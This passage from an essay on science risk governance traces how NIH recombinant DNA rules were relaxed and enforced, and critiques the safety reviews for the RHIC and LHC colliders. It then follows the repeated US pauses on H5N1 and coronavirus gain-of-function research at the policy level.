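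The changes of 1981 and 1982 owed more to accumulated experience. Talbot, an NIH official, wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant organisms without any demonstrated hazard. Some of the organisers of Asilomar now wanted to make the rules voluntary. Distillations reports that the rules became voluntary in 1981, but Talbot describes them as still compulsory in 1983 for institutions with NIH funding.

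The 1979 guidelines included a procedure for changing them. Anyone could propose a revision, and the NIH would publish it for comment at least 30 days before the advisory committee discussed it in public. The first revision had taken two and a half years, but from then on the NIH revised the rules about every three months. The growing evidence of safety explains part of the faster pace, but the NIH could not have acted on that evidence so quickly under the old arrangements.

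### The limits of a funding condition

In 1977 a San Francisco laboratory, competing with other groups to copy the rat gene for insulin, used a forbidden plasmid. The advisory committee had recommended the plasmid, but the NIH director had not yet certified it. The scientists said they destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. Later that year the NIH told a laboratory at Harvard Medical School to stop its recombinant DNA work because the laboratory lacked the required approval.

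Neither case seems to have endangered anyone. But the San Francisco breach showed how much the system relied on scientists to report their own violations, at a time when being first to copy a gene could bring fame and money.

The NIH could impose serious penalties once it knew about a violation. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without permission to try to treat two patients with an inherited blood disorder, one in Israel and one in Italy. The penalties, which the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir describes as rather harsh, affected Cline's existing grants and his chances of getting new ones for three years. They may have deterred others, but they came too late to protect the two patients.

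Companies that took no federal money had no grants to lose, but from January 1980 they could voluntarily register experiments with the NIH, and many did. Among other reasons, they feared stricter laws and wanted official approval for their safety measures. A company that wanted to keep its work secret could stay out unless local law required it to take part.

### Fifty years later

The guidelines are still in force but now require little of the biologists they were written for. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) lists most DNA copying in *E. coli* K-12 as exempt.

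In August 2026, a month after the US government banned dangerous gain-of-function research, the NIH proposed replacing the guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a policy for laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health. The policy would cover natural pathogens, genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants, and toxins. The comment period closed on 19 October.

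The draft is based on what the organism or toxin could do to people, which would correct an oddity that has lasted since 1976. The guidelines apply to recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so they cover a laboratory making a harmless modified cell but may not cover one growing a deadly, unmodified virus. That made some sense when people thought joining DNA might itself be dangerous.

Some of the practical changes also look useful. NIH (2026) explains that a few members of a university's safety committee could approve certain low-risk experiments without the other members, which the current rules do not permit. Institutions would have to post all their incident reports on a public website. The public can now get the reports sent to the NIH only through freedom-of-information requests. A public record of minor accidents could help researchers learn which precautions fail, though institutions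 may report less if they expect embarrassment.

The proposal keeps the old means of enforcement. It would apply to all relevant research at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects funded by others. Institutions without NIH funding would still be exempt, and the NIH has asked for ideas on how to encourage them to comply voluntarily.

The strict rules for ordinary recombinant DNA work were interim, and the NIH had removed most of them by about 1982. Fredrickson said that the 1979 version of the guidelines even provided for their eventual elimination. But the guidelines as a whole did not remain interim throughout these 50 years. They acquired new purposes, such as the review of gene therapy in the 1980s, and no deadline required anyone to ask whether the original category still made sense. The 1979 procedure worked well for changing individual requirements but did not force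 anyone to reconsider the guidelines as a whole.

### Did containment buy time?

The rules probably reduced accidental releases, although the organisms turned out to be much less dangerous than people had feared. Grace notes that Berg and the geneticist George Church count better laboratory safety among Asilomar's most important results. Safer practices were useful however dangerous the new organisms were, because biologists who stopped sucking cultures into tubes by mouth were also better protected from natural infections.

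The NIH relaxed the rules partly because of findings made while they were in force, which was a clear improvement on the 1974 pause. But the rules produced only some of the knowledge needed to relax them. They let biologists continue the research that revealed introns and built up a safety record, but they made the most direct test of the danger slower and harder. The Falmouth conclusion came largely from consulting people who already understood infections.

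Without the guidelines, biologists would have gained experience faster, and the NIH would have had less reason to organise the Falmouth workshop or pay for the polyoma experiments. Some towns would probably have imposed their own bans. The foreword to Fredrickson's memoir estimates that Asilomar and the advisory committee together delayed research by two or three years at most. That delay was reasonable given what people knew in 1976, but the NIH could have shortened it by consulting infection specialists earlier, giving priority to the risk experiments and including a revision procedure from the start.

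Containment helped because biologists could run a weakened version of an experiment and learn from it before trying the full one. Physicists planning new particle colliders could not do this when people asked whether a single collision could destroy the Earth.

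## Can an experiment be declared safe before it is run?

If a single collision could destroy the Earth, neither shielding nor a registry would help, so physicists had to settle by argument whether this was possible before they switched a machine on. They first did this in the 1970s, in a review so informal that the laboratory's management could later find no copy of it.

The Bevalac at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California fired atomic nuclei at other nuclei to squeeze them to several times their normal density. In 1974 the theorists Tsung-Dao Lee and Gian-Carlo Wick suggested that nuclear matter this dense might settle into a new form, possibly one more stable than ordinary nuclei. At a conference that year, someone asked what would happen if the new matter could grow by absorbing its surroundings. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*,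 recalls simple estimates that it would take over the Earth in seconds.

Nobody seems to have followed this up until a visiting physicist mentioned it at Berkeley in November 1977. Bernard Harvey, an associate director of the laboratory, then recruited a committee of seven, including Lee and himself. They met in January 1978 and, after a day and a half, all agreed that the Bevalac needed no special precautions. Their one-page paper argued that the new matter could grow only if it was more stable than any known nucleus and electrically neutral, because positively charged matter would repel the nuclei around it. It added that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had been hitting the Moon at similar energies for billions of years without starting any such growth.

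The Bevalac had already been colliding light nuclei for about three years when the committee met. But the meeting came well before the 1981–82 upgrade that let the machine accelerate uranium, which seems to have worried people more. Few physicists ever saw the paper, though its arguments came up again in the newspapers twenty years later.

### The alarm over RHIC

In 1999 Brookhaven was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Physicists wanted to recreate a hot soup of quarks (the particles inside protons and neutrons) that last existed just after the Big Bang. After Scientific American published an article about the plans that March, worried readers wrote in. One of them, Walter Wagner, had calculated that RHIC lacked the energy to make a small black hole, but he asked whether this was certain, since his calculations might be wrong.

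Frank Wilczek, a theoretical physicist, replied in the magazine that the black hole scenario was "incredible". He said the collisions might produce "strangelets", lumps of a new kind of matter, but that a disaster was not plausible. According to Wong's *The Safety of Strangelets*, the exchange set off a wave of newspaper stories. Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked the physicists Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek himself to review the danger. In *Review of Speculative “Disaster Scenarios” at RHIC* (1999), they considered three ways the machine might destroy the world.

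A black hole forms when enough mass occupies a small enough space. The committee measured this with the ratio 2GM/(Rc²), where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass, R the size of the region and c the speed of light. A black hole requires a ratio of about 1, but the ratio would be about 10⁻²² even if all the energy of a RHIC collision went into an unrealistically small volume.

Another fear was that empty space might not be in its lowest-energy state. If so, a violent enough disturbance could tip it into a lower one, much as a knock can make supercooled water freeze. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees had calculated that comparable collisions between cosmic rays must have happened about 10⁴⁷ times in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions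 in ten years, so the chance that it would be the first to cause such a change was at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. The committee's limit for nuclei as heavy as gold, which are rarer in cosmic rays, was weaker but still 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

Strangelets took up most of the report. They would contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei, and some theorists think that large amounts of such matter could be more stable than ordinary matter. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a positively charged nucleus. It could then pick up electrons, become negative again and absorb another nucleus. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, estimated that the Earth would end up as a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positive strangelet would gather electrons and behave like an unusual atom.

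For a disaster to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk and negatively charged, a collision would have to make a small lump of it, called a strangelet, and the strangelet would have to last long enough to reach ordinary matter. Jaffe's committee thought all of this unlikely, especially that a collision would make a strangelet, because strangelets would be cold and fragile and the collisions are extremely hot. Extrapolating from earlier experiments, the committee estimated that a typical dangerous strangelet would appear once in 10⁴⁶ collisions.

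### The argument from the Moon

The committee acknowledged that physicists could not use the theory of quarks to predict everything about strange matter. It therefore also looked for evidence that depended less on theory, and found some on the Moon, which has no atmosphere to protect it from cosmic rays:

1. Cosmic rays include iron nuclei, and so does the lunar soil. They collide about 60 billion times a second at energies at least as high as those of an older Brookhaven accelerator, the AGS.
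2. Over five billion years, that makes about 10²⁸ collisions.
3. The Moon has not turned into strange matter, so the chance that one of these collisions sets off a disaster is unlikely to be much more than one in 10²⁸.
4. If RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions are no more dangerous than these, the chance of a disaster in ten years is less than about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Step 3 slightly understates how high the risk could be. If the chance were exactly one in 10²⁸, we would expect one disaster on the Moon, but there would still be a 37% probability (e⁻¹) of none. To be 95% confident, we have to allow for a chance three times as high. This hardly matters for a number as small as 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

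The assumption in step 4 matters far more. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the debris keeps moving at nearly the speed of light. A strangelet moving that fast would probably hit other nuclei in the soil and break up before it could start growing. At RHIC, the beams meet head-on with equal momentum, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest and survive. The Moon might therefore have survived only because any strangelets formed there were moving too fast to grow.

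The committee allowed for this by assuming that strangelets were about a million times less likely to survive on the Moon than at RHIC, which it considered a cautious figure. It also had to decide which lunar collisions were similar enough to RHIC's, because very heavy nuclei like gold are scarce in cosmic rays, particularly at high energies. The answer depended heavily on that choice:

| Lunar collisions treated as equivalent to RHIC's | Highest chance of disaster in ten years |
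|---|---|
| Iron with iron, at the lower energy | 1 in 50 billion |
| Very heavy nuclei with iron, at the lower energy | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron with iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Very heavy nuclei with iron, at RHIC's energy | No useful limit |

Jaffe and colleagues preferred the first row because they thought that strangelets would form more easily at lower energies and that iron was nearly as good a test as gold. These are reasonable judgements, but they come from the theory that the evidence from the Moon was supposed to make unnecessary.

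Dar and colleagues took the problem of speed more seriously. They considered the worst case, in which collisions produce only slow strangelets, and looked for somewhere in nature where these would survive. Cosmic rays sometimes collide head-on in space, much as the beams do at RHIC. A slow strangelet made there would drift in the gas between the stars until the gas collapsed into a star, which the strangelet would then consume in something like a supernova.

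If p is the chance of making a slow strangelet in one collision, the chance that a star like the Sun contains one is about 10¹⁶ × p. A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars and no more than about five supernovae every thousand years. Dar and colleagues argued that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had raised that rate by half, so p had to be below 10⁻¹⁹. That limits the chance of disaster over ten years at RHIC to one in 50 million.

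But this argument has a gap too. A strangelet might last more than a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form. In space it would decay harmlessly, but at RHIC it would have time to reach solid matter and start growing. Kent (2000) deliberately played devil's advocate in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* and found other gaps. For instance, a strangelet might become harmless by absorbing hydrogen, which makes up most of the gas in space, but keep growing among the heavier nuclei on Earth.

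Jaffe and colleagues conceded in their revised report that on worst-case assumptions "there is no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". They rightly argued that inventing ways around the evidence does not make strangelets any more likely to exist. But the case for RHIC's safety still ultimately depended on theoretical reasons for thinking that collisions could not make dangerous strangelets.

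### What risk would have been acceptable?

The committee had been more confident about the astronomical evidence in its first report. Physics Today's *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC* (2000) quoted the report's conclusion that the disasters were "firmly excluded by existing empirical evidence, compelling theoretical arguments, or both". In that report, the committee gave weaker limits than in the revised one, and described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

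Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that such numbers are not small when everyone on Earth is at stake. There were about six billion people at the time. Multiplying that by Dar and colleagues' limit gives

6,000,000,000 × 0.00000002 = 120

expected deaths. The weakest of the limits in the committee's revised report, one in 100,000, gives 60,000. Kent argued that nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as a certain loss of the same average size.

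Each figure is the largest expected death toll from RHIC that the evidence did not rule out, not an estimate of how many people it would kill. Kent said the true risk was exactly zero if current theory was right. He was criticising the claim that the astronomical limits were reassuring enough by themselves, and he left the theoretical arguments aside.

Alvaro De Rújula told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. His objection would have been valid if Kent had treated the limit as the actual probability. But De Rújula and his co-authors had called their limit "safe and stringent" and said RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. By their own figures, the limit over that period adds up to one expected disaster. They had not shown that such a run would be safe, and asking how many deaths their limit would permit was a fair test of their claim.

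The Brookhaven committee accepted more of the criticism. It removed the reassuring descriptions of its limits and said it would not try to decide how much risk was acceptable. Kent thought this was adequate as science but troubling as policy, because he understood that the government had based its approval of RHIC partly on the first version. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

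Nobody had agreed on an acceptable risk beforehand. During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly decided that the first atomic bomb test should not go ahead if it had more than a three in a million chance of destroying the world. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, later suggested that Compton had made the number up. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven considered comparing the risk from colliders with the risk that an asteroid would wipe out humanity, which is roughly one in a billion a year. Kent argued that a danger people cannot easily avoid does not justify adding one they can.

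Kent started from British policy on nuclear waste, which allowed at most a one in a million chance per year of killing about five people. Applying the same standard to the world's population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and counting future generations lowers it to 10⁻²². It is hard to see how any safety report could meet the stricter limit, since the chance of a mistake in the report is far higher than that. But a less strict threshold would still be useful. If Brookhaven had chosen one before it saw the results, it would have known whether a risk of one in 100,000 was acceptable.

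### Evidence from our own survival

Even the argument about the collapse of empty space, which seemed to have an enormous margin of safety, has a less obvious problem, which is that our survival does not show that such collapses are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that people can only ever find that their own part of the universe has survived. If a collapse sterilised a typical region every 10,000 years, the few remaining observers would still look back on a long and peaceful past.

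The problem is less serious for strangelets and black holes, because we can look at objects whose destruction would not necessarily have killed us, such as very old stars. But if empty space itself changed state, the destruction would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could observe it before it reached them.

Tegmark and Bostrom solved this problem by looking at when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If collapses were frequent, few regions would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They concluded that such a catastrophe happens less often than about once in a billion years. Assuming that cosmic rays are at least 1,000 times as likely as colliders to cause one, they put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² a year.

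Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the argument from the Earth's age does not work for most disasters. A strangelet cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet, so a planet that forms late is as likely as an early one to survive long enough to produce observers. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom rely on the Earth's age only for the collapse of empty space, which could destroy a region before it had any planets, and they thank Kent for spotting loopholes. Kent also questioned the factor of 1,000, because the Brookhaven committee's most cautious assumptions supported a factor of only about ten.

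RHIC had been running for five years by then. Neither Jaffe's committee nor Dar and colleagues had dealt with the problem, and the physicists who approved the machine do not seem to have noticed it.

### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The Brookhaven committee had also written that colliders able to make black holes were "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was already building, might produce them if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger over very short distances.

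*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how CERN's safety argument changed. In 2003 a CERN group argued that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once by emitting Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed. The following year a pioneer of the theory cast doubt on it, and CERN commissioned more work. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) still expected black holes to evaporate before they reached the detector walls, but by then CERN had another safety argument in case they did not.

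*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) had to account for the same difference in speed that had weakened the argument from the Moon. A stable black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and, if it had no electric charge, could pass straight through the Earth. One made at the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it.

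Giddings and Mangano gave several reasons not to worry. Black holes should evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, and in that case the Earth would already have stopped many such black holes made by cosmic rays, without harm. If they were both stable and neutral, the danger would depend on how quickly they grew. In some versions of the theory, a black hole would need billions of years to become a threat, but Johnson reports that with one extra dimension it might consume the Earth in 300,000 years.

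Giddings and Mangano used white dwarfs, the very dense remains of stars, to rule out the faster cases. A white dwarf could stop even a fast black hole, which would then destroy the star well within the star's known age. Strong magnetic fields can slow cosmic rays before they hit, so only some white dwarfs were suitable. Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that Giddings and Mangano found eight with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

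This argument was better than the one from the Moon because it started from the possibility that the accepted theory was wrong. It still relied on models of how black holes grow and how cosmic rays reach white dwarfs. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that danger remained possible, and Johnson says that before the LHC started, Giddings and Mangano answered only some of Plaga's points.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

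In a talk, Mangano put the chance that a suitable white dwarf would have survived, if the LHC's black holes were dangerous, at less than 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of not having made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained how to take this into account. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

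where P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed. A safety report can provide only the first of these.

Suppose that physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion. There is a one in 1,000 chance that their argument contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is one in 10,000. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.0001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000001

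or about one in ten million, a hundred times higher than the calculated figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Reducing the calculated risk to one in a trillion would make hardly any difference, but halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve the total. Once the calculated risk is very small, it is more useful to check the argument than to push the number lower.

A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. They count about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of failing. Physicists have also made serious mistakes when the stakes were high. In 1954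 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight, because its designers had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

Ord and colleagues admitted that we have very little idea what value to give P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. A mistake about white dwarfs would not make a black hole dangerous, and people often give bad arguments for true conclusions. If someone thinks the risk would still be only one in a billion even if the argument failed, the formula leaves the original estimate unchanged.

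Ord and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument, and said that CERN's report should not be the last word. This seems too pessimistic about black holes. Even without the evidence from white dwarfs, a disaster would need extra dimensions of the right kind, and black holes that lose their charge but never evaporate. But Ord and colleagues were right that somebody should have made the case explicitly.

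Ord and colleagues addressed the objection that the same reasoning could forbid anything, including dropping a pencil. They answered that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause a catastrophe. Physicists had described a mechanism for colliders, though nearly all of them doubted it.

Independent arguments greatly reduce the chance that a safety case fails. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano's case because each part covers a possible failure of the one before. But arguments by the same authors, using some of the same physics, are unlikely to be fully independent.

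### The panels and the courts

Most of the people who judged whether the colliders were safe wanted them to run. Richard Posner, an American judge who wrote a book about catastrophic risks, complained that the RHIC committee's members had strong motives to let the experiments go ahead. Kapusta replied that the committee's two experimenters had never worked in the same collaboration, that its two theorists had not written papers together, and that physicists enjoy attacking each other's work. This is a good reason to think they would have caught each other's errors, but it does not answer Posner's complaint, because physicists who attack each other's work may still all want a new collider.

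CERN's reviewers were closer to the project. Johnson describes all five members of the LHC safety group as CERN theorists, although the group's report lists a different affiliation for one of them, Igor Tkachev. Mangano, also a member, had co-written the paper the group relied on most. Giddings was expecting to take up a visiting position at CERN. In 2010 John Ellis, another member, said such reviews had no scientific motivation and called them "a foregone conclusion". CERN's chief scientist had told The New Yorker in 2007 that officials were instructed to describe the probability of disaster as zero.

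About half the world's particle physicists use CERN, so it is hard to find experts with no connection to it. Kent himself had financial support from CERN while writing his critique. A practical alternative, which the physicist Francesco Calogero suggested in 2000, is to appoint one team to assess the danger objectively and another to try to prove that the experiment is dangerous. Something like this happened by accident at RHIC, where Dar and colleagues found a flaw in the argument from the Moon and Kent found flaws in their own argument. But Kent was a volunteer, and his papers appeared after the machine had started.

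Some opponents went to court. In March 2008 Walter Wagner, who had written to Scientific American about RHIC, and a co-plaintiff sued in Hawaii to stop the LHC. A federal judge dismissed the case that September without deciding whether the collider was safe, because the American contribution to it was too small to give the court jurisdiction under US environmental law. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order against the LHC in 2008, and Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint two years later.

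Judges cannot be expected to check calculations about black holes. Johnson suggests that they could instead ask whether the reviewers had careers at stake and how complicated their reasoning was, since a long argument leaves more room for bias. These questions can help a judge decide how much to trust a report, but people with a stake in the outcome sometimes give complicated arguments that are correct. The answers would be a better basis for ordering an independent review than for closing a laboratory.

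### Reviews that never stopped a machine

RHIC began colliding gold nuclei in June 2000 and ran for more than two decades. The LHC has been colliding particles since 2009. Neither has harmed anyone outside the laboratory, but this is weak evidence that the safety arguments were sound, because a reckless experiment can easily end without harm and, as Tegmark and Bostrom's argument implies, nobody would have survived a catastrophe to record it.

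The particles from the collisions are more informative. Before RHIC started, experimenters at the AGS had looked for strangelets and found none in about a billion collisions. RHIC's STAR experiment also found none in a search published in 2007. Ellis and colleagues noted that the mixture of particles at RHIC fitted simple models of a hot gas, which made strangelets unlikely at the LHC. Physicists had to run each machine to get some evidence about the next.

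Some useful findings did not require a collider. Wong reports a study by Jes Madsen, a Danish physicist, which concluded that small strangelets would be very unstable and large ones very hard to make, while those in between would have a positive charge. The study appeared in November 2000, two months after Kent's critique of the astronomical limits and five months after RHIC's first collisions. Waiting half a year would therefore have allowed a stronger case for safety. The delay would have left the machine idle and frustrated some physicists, though it is very unlikely that anything they learned would have made Brookhaven cancel the project.

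None of the reviews delayed a collider or changed how its operators ran it, so none of them reduced a possible harm. Physicists learned from the reviews, and the arguments improved considerably between 1978 and 2008, but the decision was always the same. When its first argument about black holes came into doubt, CERN commissioned another, which also led to the conclusion that the LHC was safe. We would expect this if the LHC was safe for several reasons, but also if CERN had already made up its mind. Without a threshold, outsiders could not easily tell the difference.

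The colliders would almost certainly have run just as safely without a review. The public argument was useful mainly because people found real mistakes in the reasoning, which they might not have looked for if Scientific American's readers had not complained. The physicists also had an unusual advantage over people who assess other new hazards, including those who write safety cases for AI models, because cosmic rays had been producing roughly comparable collisions for billions of years.

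The reviews also came late. Brookhaven had finished building RHIC before Marburger appointed his committee, and Giddings and Mangano's paper appeared about three months before CERN first switched on the LHC. The laboratories could have agreed on an acceptable risk and paid a team of critics while they were still designing the machines, when acting on an unfavorable finding would have cost much less.

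## Why have repeated pauses on gain-of-function research not settled its risks?

Physicists could study the Moon and old stars to see what violent collisions had done in the past, but virologists had no comparable record from which to learn whether a deadly bird flu could start spreading between people. In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered the virus to find out, so the experiment itself was hazardous. Since then, scientists or the US government have paused this kind of work three times, and experts still disagree widely about how dangerous it is.

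### The ferret experiments

H5N1 influenza kills poultry in huge numbers and occasionally infects people, usually those who have handled sick birds. Between 2003 and the end of 2011, doctors confirmed fewer than 600 human cases, and more than half of the patients died. The true death rate was probably lower, because doctors miss mild cases. The virus rarely passed from one person to another, and some virologists doubted that it could evolve to do so easily.

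Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, both with NIH funding, separately made viruses that carried an H5N1 surface protein and could spread through the air between ferrets in neighbouring cages. Flu researchers use ferrets because they catch the disease much as people do. The ferrets infected through the air survived. The experiments showed that H5N1 could become able to spread between mammals, but nobody knows whether these viruses would have spread between people, and it would be unethical to test that.

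In December 2011 a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the work. Governments then tried to find a way to share the details only with scientists who needed them, but failed, partly because nobody could decide who qualified. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay. The US board reviewed revised versions of the papers in March and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's, but only 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before sending his paper to the journal. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

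The dispute over publication mattered for deliberate misuse. It did nothing about accidents, because the viruses already existed and were sitting in freezers.

### Sixty days that became a year

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop gain-of-function experiments for 60 days, but nobody promised any research into the risks. The researchers wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments discuss it. Yandell gives the same reason for the halt in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

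The most relevant finding of that year came from Colin Russell, Derek Smith and their colleagues, in a group led from Cambridge University. They compared the genes of the altered viruses with those of H5N1 viruses from birds and people, and found that some natural strains already had some of the changes they would need to spread between mammals. A mathematical model suggested that the rest could arise within a single infected animal, although the researchers could not say how likely this was. A pause would not have prevented the study, because it did not require making new viruses, but the researchers could not have done it without knowing what Fouchier and Kawaoka had found.

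The finding supported arguments both for and against the research. If viruses in nature were already close to a pandemic strain, it seemed more useful to understand how one might emerge, but also more plausible that an altered virus would spread between people if it escaped.

The scientists ended their pause on 23 January 2013, a year and three days after it began. They said they had achieved its aims in countries that now had rules for the work, and that researchers who depended on American funding should wait for American rules. The US government released two documents on 21 February, one on how it would decide whether to fund such H5N1 experiments and the other on what universities should check. As at Asilomar, the scientists who had paused the work decided when to resume it, and they resumed because new procedures were in place.

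### The funding pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had a run of embarrassing safety lapses. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. It also revealed that it had contaminated a fairly harmless flu sample with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory. Workers on the NIH campus found vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room. None of these lapses involved gain-of-function research and nobody fell ill, but they made it harder to argue that the best laboratories could be trusted to avoid basic mistakes.

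On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza viruses or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. It asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 18 projects, but the NIH later exempted seven, including work meant to develop an animal in which researchers could test MERS treatments.

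*Research Reviews*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, shows how long the pause could interrupt research. In 2013, peer reviewers approved two projects on how bird flu spreads in mammals. When the pause began, the NIH moved the projects' funding to other research within the same grants. It did not let the original experiments go ahead until 2019, more than a year after the pause ended.

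This time the government did pay for a study of the risks. Critics and defenders had already produced their own estimates, which show what the study needed to resolve.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, started from American records for laboratories handling dangerous pathogens. The records showed four accidental infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Models suggested that a transmissible flu virus would spread around the world after 5% to 60% of such infections. The chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year was therefore between

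0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 and 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012

or roughly one in 10,000 to one in 800. Fouchier replied that these records came from laboratories unlike his own, where staff wore protective suits, worked through sealed cabinets and were vaccinated against H5N1. He put the risk from his work at less than one pandemic in 33 billion years.

Neither figure is very reliable. Lipsitch and Inglesby based theirs on only four infections, none involving an altered flu virus. Fouchier's figure, like the collider estimates that Ord and colleagues criticised, leaves out the chance of a mistake in the argument. Precautions also fail in ways that nobody has listed. Researchers caught SARS in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. In Beijing, the infection spread to other people and killed one researcher's mother.

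### What Gryphon could and could not measure

The NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm in Maryland, to assess the risks and benefits of the research. The firm's final report appeared in 2016 and covered accidents, deliberate misuse such as theft of a virus, and benefits in about 1,000 pages.

For accidents, Gryphon modelled the chain from a mistake in the laboratory to an infection outside it, a local outbreak and then a pandemic. It had little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes, so it mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones. A simplified version shows how this helps. Let f be how often a virus escapes from a laboratory, s the chance that an escape leads to a pandemic, and d the number of deaths if it does. The altered virus is then more dangerous than the natural one by a factor of

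(f × s₁ × d₁) ÷ (f × s₀ × d₀) = (s₁ × d₁) ÷ (s₀ × d₀)

where 1 marks the altered virus and 0 the natural one. The unknown f cancels out. This makes it possible to rank experiments, and Gryphon found that a few kinds, such as making some viruses spread more easily or evade existing immunity, added much more risk than the rest.

Much of the disagreement between Lipsitch and Fouchier was about how often viruses escape from labs. Someone who accepted all of Gryphon's comparisons could still want to ban the work if they thought escapes were common, or see no problem with it if they thought escapes almost never happened. The result also depended on which natural virus Gryphon chose for comparison. An altered strain looks much less alarming beside the 1918 pandemic virus than beside a bird flu that people rarely catch.

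Gryphon assessed the benefits through interviews and published research, without putting numbers on them. It found good support for some uses, such as making vaccine viruses grow better, but less for the claim that the most controversial experiments would help predict or prevent a pandemic. Because the government had a ratio for the risks but only a description of the benefits, it could not calculate whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

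The biosecurity board concluded in May 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies needed more oversight. This usefully narrowed the problem but did not settle whether the government should fund those studies.

### Four reviews in seven years

The NIH lifted the funding pause on 19 December 2017, when the health department adopted a new review framework, Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). Under P3CO, officials from across the department reviewed proposals for research that might make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. They considered the risks, the benefits and whether researchers could answer the same question with a safer method.

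Reviewers under the P3CO framework considered four projects, three of them in its first years, according to ASPR. They approved the two bird flu projects from 2013 with changes, and found no safer method that was equally effective. They rejected the risky parts of a third project, referred in 2019, and of a fourth, referred in 2024. The health department has not published the last two proposals because it releases information only about work it funds.

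The reviewers were willing to reject proposals, but they saw very few. The NIH, which wanted to fund the proposals, also decided which ones to refer, and critics thought it referred too few. Secrecy made this hard to check, because outsiders couldn't see which proposals the reviewers had refused or which ones the NIH had never sent them.

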